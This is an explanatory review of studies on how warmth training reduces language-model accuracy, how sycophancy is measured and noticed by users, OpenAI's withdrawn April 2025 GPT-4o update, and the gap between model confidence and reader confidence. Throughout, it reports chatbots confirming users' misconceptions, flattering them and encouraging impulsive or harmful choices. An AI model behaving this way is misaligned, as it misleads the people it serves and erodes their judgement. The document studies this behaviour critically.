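According to the paper's abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, repeats the range. An average of 7.43 is below that range. The detailed tables in the earlier version, whose figures differ slightly from those in *Nature*, explain the mismatch. The table below shows the change in accuracy after warm training, in percentage points. The last four columns are averages over the four tests.

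| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Plain question | Sad user | Mistaken user | Sad and mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −8.6 | −1.9 | −0.2 | −13.0 | −5.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 0.0 | −2.7 | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | +1.2 | +0.1 | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
| Llama 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.8 | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.8 | −6.9 |

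The full tables cover 90 combinations of model, context and belief. Only about a third show a loss of 10 points or more, and nearly all of those involve Mistral Small or Qwen 32B. All four losses above 20 points occur in Qwen 32B. The range of 10 to 30 points therefore describes the worst conditions, mostly in these two models. On plain questions, the loss ranges from almost nothing to 15 points.

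The effect of sadness also varied between models. Adding a sad sentence changed the accuracy of the original models by at most 1.3 points. Among the warm models, it lowered accuracy by about 12 points each for Qwen 32B and Llama 8B and by 7 for Llama 70B, barely changed it for GPT-4o, and raised it by almost 5 for Mistral Small. The average of 11.9 points is therefore a poor guide to how sadness would affect any particular warm model.

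### What the standard benchmarks missed

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that training models to be warm left their general capabilities intact, except that Llama 8B scored lower on MMLU. GPT-4o's MMLU score also fell by more than its margin of error, but only by 2.1 points.

A developer who checked only MMLU would have been misled about which model lost more accuracy on the four tests' plain questions. Llama 8B lost the most on MMLU and the least on the plain questions, while Mistral Small lost 15 points on the plain questions and nothing on MMLU.

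One likely reason is the form of the answer. An MMLU answer is one of four options and a GSM8K answer is a number, which leaves little room for reassurance or for treating a false idea as an interesting possibility. In the four tests, the models could write freely. But those tests also covered different subjects and used a setting that made the models' wording more random, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Asking the same questions in both forms would help to determine whether the form of the answer did.

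Llama 8B's drop on MMLU may be partly due to answer formatting. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) avoided multiple-choice questions in its safety tests because warm training makes models worse at following the required answer format.

### Length, cold training and prompts

Warm training also changed other traits, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the higher error rate. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers were more often wrong. But the error rate fell by only 0.32 points for every extra 100 characters, so the 143-character difference explains about half a point. After adjusting for length, warm training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a general weakening of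 their safety training is an unlikely cause.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained models to be colder instead of warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a direct, concise and neutral style, then trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the result. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79 percent of the conditions. So for these models, training on rewritten ShareGPT conversations isn't enough to cause the warm models' loss of accuracy.

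Cold training also helps to address the concern that GPT-4o introduced factual errors while making the responses warmer, and that the models learned to be wrong from those errors. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 rewritten responses with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6 percent of the full set could have changed in meaning. Cheung and Yang, who used GPT-4o to rewrite conversations from the same collection, judged that 95 of 100 had kept their content. According to the earlier version of the Oxford study, GPT-4o produced the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Most factual errors in the warm data would therefore probably have carried over to the cold data, yet the cold models were no less accurate.

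The cold-trained models are an imperfect control. Mistral Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions, had no cold version. GPT-4o's cold training used a lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments at each step, so the model may have changed less for that reason alone. Cold training also raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78 to 85 percent, so part of the difference between its warm and cold versions comes from a benefit of the cold style.

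Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in a prompt instead of retraining the models. The effects were weaker and less consistent. On plain questions, the prompt lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy by 4 points but raised Llama 70B's by 4. When the user was both sad and mistaken, it lowered Qwen's by 10 points and Llama's by 4. Prompting for warmth can therefore reduce accuracy, but doesn't always.

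### A comparison with unrewritten conversations

The *Nature* study didn't include the most direct comparison, which would be with models trained on the same conversations in their original wording. Shi and colleagues ran that comparison with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and three smaller models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They also built a second set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the same kinds of task as their tests.

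The table averages their results over the three models. Accuracy is the average for TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. Empathy is GPT-4o's score for answers to mental health questions, and the untrained models averaged 3.7.

| Training data | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Change in empathy score |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, original wording | −6.3 | −0.50 |
| ShareGPT, warm | −5.9 | +0.60 |
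| Matched to the tests, warm | −0.6 | −0.05 |
| Matched to the tests, tone varied by task | −1.9 | −0.04 |

Training on the original wording reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm version. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is distribution shift (a mismatch between the training data and the tests) rather than warmth. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, while the tests are mostly single questions.

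This convincingly explains the results for their own three models, but it doesn't fully account for the *Nature* results. Cold training on the ShareGPT conversations left Qwen 32B's accuracy almost unchanged and improved Llama 70B's, so the mismatch didn't harm those larger models in the same way. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which probably changed their models more. They also gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice tests.

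Their results from prompting also suggest that warmth itself can lower accuracy. With the warmth prompt from the *Nature* study, GPT-4o mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73 to 62 percent. No training took place, so a mismatch in training data can't explain the drop. But the effect depended on the task and the model. The same prompt raised Llama 8B's score on GSM8K from 39 to 65 percent, perhaps because the longer instructions led it to work through the problems, but halved its score on medical reasoning.

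A better test would be to train Qwen 32B and Llama 70B on the original wording and then give them questions written as if by sad and mistaken users. If those models lost as much accuracy as the warm ones, distribution shift would be the better explanation.

### Warm models that stay accurate

Even if warmth caused the losses in the *Nature* study, only one style of warmth may be responsible. The rewriting instructions specified a supportive friend who validates feelings. A friend who gently corrects a mistake can also seem warm, but the instructions didn't include that. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method of making a model warm would have the same effect.

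The warm version of Shi and colleagues' second training set reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points. This may not solve the problem, because the training also failed to raise the empathy score on mental health questions. It did have some effect. On a separate set of everyday and factual questions, the warm models scored higher than both the originals and the models with varied tone in 17 of 18 comparisons on six automatic measures of empathy. The training probably instilled less warmth than the ShareGPT version, and a weaker trait may reduce performance less, as Bhalla and colleagues found for playfulness. The training also included questions similar to the tests, which could have offset a loss of accuracy.

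Another approach makes warmth depend on the task. In the last version in the table, the models learned to be direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm with people who wanted emotional support. This didn't improve factual accuracy, but it seemed to help with honesty. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models lost 9 to 23 points. When tone varied by task, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20. These differences are rough, because the test has only 125 questions and its scores swung widely with every kind of training.

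Shi and colleagues also added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions. Llama 8B's score on TriviaQA fell by 5 points with the warm training and 4 points without it. Ibrahim and colleagues found a much larger gap of 13 points for the same model with sad users. Either the weaker training or the averaging over four emotions may explain the difference.

Cheung and Yang tried to separate warmth from compliance in the training examples. They rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the model's replies to be warm and calming, so that the model learned from conversations in which it stayed friendly without giving in. Four small models trained this way were less likely to comply with harmful requests than models with ordinary warm training, but still scored as warmer than the original models. Their MMLU scores fell modestly. The study didn't test whether the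 models corrected users' factual mistakes, but its method is close to Ibrahim and colleagues' recommendation to train on examples of warm, honest disagreement.

It's unclear how much of this applies to commercial chatbots. The University of Oxford's press release describes the training as similar to what many companies use, but the *Nature* article more cautiously notes that companies may use more sophisticated methods. A company could, for instance, reward a model for being both warm and correct, whereas these models only imitated warm examples. The results are probably a better guide to small companion apps, whose developers are more likely to rely on simple fine-tuning. Maiya and colleagues' "loving" personas lost little on most benchmarks, but nobody tested them with sad or mistaken users, so those results don't answer the question either.

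The tension seems to remain in newer models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing a point. An AI judge gave separate scores for not giving in and for acknowledging the user's feelings, so a model could do well on both. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure. Instructing them to put accuracy first made them give in less, but it also made them colder.

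## Sycophancy as tests find it and as users notice it

Ibrahim and colleagues could tell when a model wrongly agreed with a user because their questions had known correct answers. Requests for advice usually don't, so researchers need another standard for how much agreement is too much. Users have even less evidence to judge by, because they rarely see what the model would have told someone with the opposite view.

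### Objecting to a correct answer

In the simplest test of sycophancy, a model answers a question, a scripted user objects, and the researcher counts how often the model gives up a correct answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) mentions that researchers also check whether a model repeats a user's false assumption or adjusts its feedback to suit the user's preferences.

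The number of abandoned answers can mislead on its own, since a good model should change its answer when the objection is right. Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 100 questions right, and the user objects to every answer. A gives up 20 correct answers and corrects 15 wrong ones. B gives up 8 correct answers and corrects 3 wrong ones. Both finish with the same accuracy, 75%.

By the usual count, A is more sycophantic, because it gave up 25 percent of its correct answers and B only 10 percent. But A's changes depended more on whether the answer was wrong. A changed 75 percent of its wrong answers, three times its rate for correct ones, while B changed 15 percent, one and a half times its rate for correct ones. A user who objects only with good reason would do better with A, and one who is often mistaken would do better with B.

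Standard benchmarks can miss sycophancy because their questions don't usually include a user's opinion. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots built from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one of which was instructed to be sycophantic. On MMLU's college computer science questions, the more sycophantic chatbot scored 82 percent and the other scored 80. On the high school questions, they scored 95 and 96 percent. When both chatbots answered 80 questions that contained a misconception about a programming task, an AI judge found the less sycophantic one more accurate in 68 percent of comparisons and the more sycophantic one in 23 percent.

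### Advice without an answer key

When there is no right answer, researchers can compare a model's advice with other people's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used this approach on 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. (Three of the researchers, Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky, also developed the SocioT warmth metric.) An AI judge labelled whether each response explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The score is

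endorsement rate = approving responses / (approving + disapproving responses)

The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first was 3,027 requests for advice. Human replies, from Reddit users and professional columnists, had an endorsement rate of 39 percent, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on each post said that they were, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature, and the models' endorsement rate was 47 percent.

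The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case from the forum. The poster had left a bag of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The paper's main finding is that models affirm users "49% more often" than people do. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, since 49 is the rounded average of 48, 51 and 47, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from the forum's human rate of zero. That rate is zero only because the researchers chose posts whose writers forum users had blamed. Other people would probably have sided with some of the writers, although Cheng and colleagues report that the result holds when they use paid workers' judgements instead.

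The endorsement rate also leaves out responses that answer the question without judging the user. For the typical model, the rate is based on 885 responses to the advice requests and 1,432 to the harmful statements, less than a third of each set. The forum posts avoid this problem in a rather artificial way. According to an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to reply with only a verdict. The test therefore shows which side a model takes when forced to choose, and a longer reply might have been more balanced.

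Another method, which needs no human standard, is to ask the same question for two users who lean in opposite directions and check whether the advice changes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did this with 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger. An AI judge listed the arguments the chatbot raised. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Part of that gap could reflect what users said during the conversation, but it was still 23 points in the chatbot's first reply to a standard opening message.

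The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's side than against it, and the researchers found no clear upward trend since 2024. This method detects one-sided advice, but some one-sidedness may be helpful. A person who has decided to save more might reasonably want reasons to stick to the plan.

### Eight statements about flattery

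None of these tests measures whether people find a response sycophantic. Rehani and colleagues developed a rating scale for this. They began with 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, and tested them on three samples totalling 877 people. Each person read one conversation between a chatbot and someone else, then rated the chatbot. The researchers kept eight statements, which form three groups.

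In the second and third samples, the chatbot had instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's views. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 in the second sample, then the correlations with other impressions in the second and third samples.

| Group and its statements | High-sycophancy chatbot | Low-sycophancy chatbot | Correlation with trust | Correlation with wanting to use it |
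|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement: supports the user's view, doesn't disagree, doesn't question assumptions | 4.46 | 2.70 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness: flatters too much, seems eager to please, tries to win favour | 3.82 | 2.17 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement: seems enthusiastic, seems excited to engage | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 |

Readers could easily tell the two chatbots apart. In the second sample, the gap in overall sycophancy ratings was 2.32 standard deviations (*d*). If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random reader of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher score than a random reader of the other about 95 percent of the time. In the third sample, which read different conversations, the gap was 1.57 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to about 87 percent. One chatbot had been told to flatter and the other to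 argue, so these results don't show how well readers would tell two ordinary chatbots apart.

People tended to distrust a chatbot they found obsequious and to like one they found excited. Uncritical agreement made almost no difference to trust. The overall score combines these opposite patterns, and its correlation with trust was close to zero (−0.08 and −0.11). A company that tracked only the overall score could miss a change from excitement to obsequiousness. The correlations don't show that excitement causes trust, because someone who already likes a chatbot may describe it as excited, which would be another halo effect.

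It's also debatable whether excitement belongs in a measure of sycophancy, since someone can be excited by a conversation and still disagree. Excitement differed by only about half a standard deviation between the two chatbots, and Rehani and colleagues suggest that it may be the least necessary of the three.

The researchers also had three AI judges rate all 838 conversations in their collection, and concluded that the judges can do what human raters do. The judges separated the two kinds of chatbot by 4.47 to 5.09 standard deviations. But they rated the sycophantic chatbot 1.9 to 2.2 points higher for excitement, while people saw a difference of only 0.4 points. People read only a small part of the collection, but a gap this large suggests that the judges, unlike the human readers, treated excitement as part of general sycophancy.

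### Students who didn't notice

Bo and colleagues tested whether people notice sycophancy while using a chatbot. They asked 24 university students, who knew the basics but weren't experts, to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. A separate model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot tended to confirm these misconceptions, and the other tended to correct them.

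Students achieved an average of 49 percent of the possible improvement in the program's accuracy with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5 percent with the more sycophantic one. The latter result was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students relied on both chatbots about equally, but they followed unhelpful advice in 47 percent of interactions with the more sycophantic one, compared with 3 percent with the other.

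The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot made their ratings more accurate, especially on statements they had been wrong about, while the more sycophantic one had no clear effect.

When interviewers asked the students to compare the two chatbots, only seven described a difference related to sycophancy. Five mentioned something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed no difference. The students did not rate either chatbot as significantly more helpful, reliable or enjoyable, though a study of 24 people could miss a moderate difference. Students did notice some of the effects, reporting that the less sycophantic chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and that their program improved more with it. Some blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the more sycophantic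 chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked open-ended questions.

The damage to the students' work is probably greater than an ordinary chatbot would cause. The less sycophantic chatbot had help from a model that knew the solutions, and Bo and colleagues encouraged the students to state their theories, which gave the more sycophantic one more mistakes to confirm. The finding that most students missed the sycophancy doesn't depend on the size of the damage.

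### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined they had written a forum post, then read one reply to it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

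People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. They trusted it 8 to 9 percent more and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again. They also felt more in the right (by 1.04 points) and were less willing to apologise or make amends (by 0.49 points). In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 50 percent of those with the sycophantic version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

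Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. According to the earlier version of the study, they did so about as often as people who had talked to the critical chatbot. In one of the two experiments with imagined disputes, participants who were told that an AI system had written the reply trusted it less than those who were told a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

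These results show that people prefer support to criticism, but not that they prefer flattery to balanced advice. The critical version had instructions to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A 0.46-point advantage over such a harsh alternative is fairly small. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Also, no independent judge assessed the real conflicts. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, so the results show that the chatbot influenced them, but not how often it misled them.

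*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used a more typical chatbot for comparison. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, first saying which way they leaned. For each decision, the study randomly assigned them to no chat, a chatbot similar to ordinary commercial ones, or a version told to make them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes.

Polarisation here is the gap between the average final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the user's side. With the more sycophantic version, 77 percent of the arguments supported the user's side, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. So sycophancy affected choices, but the useful information in the ordinary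 chatbot's advice seems to have outweighed that effect. The ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82 percent expected the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. But the decisions were mostly about money, forecasts and policy, and the study's researchers accept that sycophancy may do more harm when a person's identity or self-image is at stake.

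Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. The choice of model made a larger difference to usefulness, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o.

This result seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues', but the two studies compared different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Less sycophantic version | More sycophantic version | Which one users rated higher |
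|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | Treats the user's actions as wrong | Treats them as justified | More sycophantic |
| Bo and colleagues | Corrects misconceptions politely | Confirms misconceptions | No clear difference in helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Leans towards the user, like most chatbots | Leans much further towards the user | Less sycophantic, by a little |

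People may dislike a chatbot that condemns them but gain little from more agreement once it is reasonably friendly, which would fit all three results. The subject matter also differed, so a firmer test would compare several levels of sycophancy on the same conflicts.

### Why readers may see what users miss

Rehani and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be less visible to the person receiving it than to an outside reader, who has no stake in the user's opinion and isn't being flattered. People usually think that what they say makes sense, so a chatbot that agrees may seem to have understood them. Flattery can also please people when it is clearly insincere. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, since nobody in their study rated their own conversations.

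Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined disputes suggest that taking the user's side may be enough. Participants only read a reply about a stranger's dispute and were asked to imagine being the person in it, yet they also preferred the sycophantic version. In one of these experiments, the difference in perceived quality was 0.64 points, at least as large as in the live conversations. Rehani and colleagues' readers, by contrast, judged two other parties. The two groups also rated different things, and a reader can recognise flattery and still consider the reply good.

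Bo and colleagues' students also had less to notice. Rehani and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot flattered people openly. Bo and colleagues varied agreement with misconceptions and tried to keep the chatbots otherwise similar, so a student had to know that an idea was wrong to realise that the chatbot shouldn't have agreed. The readers were also given specific statements about flattery and disagreement to rate, while the students had to think of the difference themselves after a demanding task. One student explained that people who are stuck in their own heads follow the same path and don't notice.

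As with Becker and colleagues' robot, users and outside readers would need to rate the same conversations, this time using the eight statements. If the readers still gave higher sycophancy scores than the users, the likely reason would be the users' position as participants in the conversation.

### How some users detect it, and why some welcome it

Many people know that chatbots flatter users, as Jurafsky, the senior author of the Cheng study, says in a Stanford University news article (2026). But people who know this can still miss a particular case. When Bo and colleagues asked about chatbots in daily life, 12 of the 24 students described ones that changed their answers to keep agreeing with the user. Eight of those 12 had not identified sycophancy as the difference between the two chatbots in the experiment.

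*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people detect sycophancy on their own, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering July to December 2025. Some users recognised stock praise, such as a reply that began by calling an ordinary question brilliant. Others ran tests by proposing a business idea they knew was bad, asking the same question with a different slant, comparing the answer with another model's or, in one case, pretending to be someone else.

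Most of these methods give the user something to compare with the original answer, which a single conversation doesn't provide. Asking the same question with a different slant is close to the method in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Users also tried to prevent sycophancy by wording questions neutrally or instructing the model to challenge them. Some switched to another model or skipped over the compliments.

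Other users valued the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some compared it to a therapist's unconditional acceptance, and some credited it with helping them through a crisis. Others said they had become dependent on it. One person lost all motivation for a project after realising that their confidence had come from ChatGPT's praise.

Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. But much of what these users valued was emotional support, which a chatbot can give without agreeing with a false belief or a bad plan. For example, it can acknowledge that someone is suffering and still question their decision to cut off a friend. Doing so would lower its sycophancy score if the test measures uncritical agreement, but might not if the test measures excitement.

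The study can't show how common either reaction is. It searched for posts using words related to sycophancy, so it mostly found people who had already noticed it. It estimates that 9.5 percent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 10.0 percent positive, but these figures come from counting words on a list, a crude way to detect opinions about a particular behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

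OpenAI had to weigh conflicting measurements when it updated GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

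Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. They covered mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users.

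OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of responses, and how people used the model. The users seemed to like the update, but their approval was a poor check on sycophancy because the update had been trained partly on the same kind of feedback. If people tend to approve of flattery, rewarding approval in training produces more flattery, which then looks like an improvement in a test that counts approvals.

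The third source of evidence was experienced staff who talked to the model before release, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Like users, these testers talked to the model themselves, but their job was to judge it against OpenAI's published principles rather than to get help with a problem. That may have made them more like Rehani and colleagues' outside readers.

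OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. After two days of monitoring usage and feedback from the full release, it concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the smaller test had missed the problem because it lacked measures that could show sycophancy in enough detail. One gap may be that a rating of a single response can't capture annoyance at a pattern repeated over many responses.

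OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its earlier statement, OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several default personalities.

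How much the new tests detect will depend on which kind of sycophancy OpenAI chooses to measure. For example, a test that only checks whether a model abandons correct answers when a user objects wouldn't detect a model that encourages someone's impulsive decision. Giving users more personalities to choose from could also work against the other changes, since some users would probably choose the one that agrees with them most.

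## Confidence of the model and confidence of the reader

A reader who can't check an answer has to judge it by its wording, which may not show how likely the answer is to be right. Accuracy, model confidence and reader confidence can therefore differ. Accuracy is how often the model is right. Model confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. Reader confidence is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be right.

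Researchers measure a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question by taking the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the model chooses B with a rescaled probability of 0.7, its confidence is 70 percent, a number users don't normally see.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. To measure how far confidence departs from this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, such as 60 to 80 percent, and work out the expected calibration error (ECE):

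ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the group's average confidence and accₘ is the share of its answers that are right. An ECE of 0.15 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. As with Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' predictions, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

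In this invented example, a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Its confidence matches its accuracy on both, but it words every answer in the same assured way, so readers are 90 percent confident in each one.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 90% | 60% | | |
| Model confidence | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Reader confidence | 90% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
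| Reader confidence after a general warning | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.50 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but its readers are overconfident by 15 points on average. A general warning that the model is right only 75 percent of the time corrects their calibration, but to tell which answers to doubt, they still need a signal that varies from answer to answer.

### Three models and 301 readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of a model's confidence its answers convey to readers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 short-answer questions from TriviaQA. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability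 it gave to "true" as its confidence.

The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Of the participants, 122 read the model's default explanations and 179 read versions with altered wording and length. The table shows the results, including those for wording matched to the model's confidence.

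| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) and the model's. With default explanations it was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. The last figure is misleadingly small because GPT-4o mini was mostly underconfident about trivia, while its readers were often overconfident. On a variant of ECE that counts only overconfidence, GPT-4o mini scored 0.008 and its readers 0.084.

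The discrimination gap (the difference in AUC) was 0.16, 0.14 and 0.19. Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates readers' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues wanted a similar number of questions at each level of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini got 63 percent of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85 percent of a broader sample of 5,000. A reader who correctly expected 85 percent accuracy in ordinary use would have looked overconfident in the experiment. But the choice of questions can't explain the low AUC, because overestimating the model's overall accuracy raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

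### Longer explanations and matched wording

The altered explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long ones and 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model. The shortest contained only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about 9 words.

Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none). Length may therefore mislead people about correctness, as well as helping a response win preference votes.

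The opening words had a strong effect on reader confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues tested whether matching them to model confidence would narrow the gaps. For GPT-3.5, the best rule was to use "not sure" up to 65 percent confidence, "somewhat sure" up to 75 percent and "sure" above that. Matching reduced the discrimination gap to between 0.06 and 0.09. It also narrowed the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, readers had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the model after matching.

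This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers assigned the wordings at random and afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results, but the improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' ECE was 0.203 and their AUC 0.649, still better than with default explanations.

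Wording matched to the model's confidence didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions correctly, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In ordinary use, a warning that the model is unsure could still prompt someone to look the answer up, but chatbots don't automatically include such warnings (UC Irvine, 2025).

### Newer models and visible reasoning

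All three models are now old, but later studies also find mismatches. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88 percent but were right 79 percent of the time, and were more overconfident on harder questions. The confidence figure comes from the models' answers when asked, not from their internal probabilities.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes their internal confidence harder to measure. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), these models' uncertainty is spread across the reasoning rather than concentrated in the final answer. In four of seven comparisons, their reported confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than a measure based on answer probabilities did.

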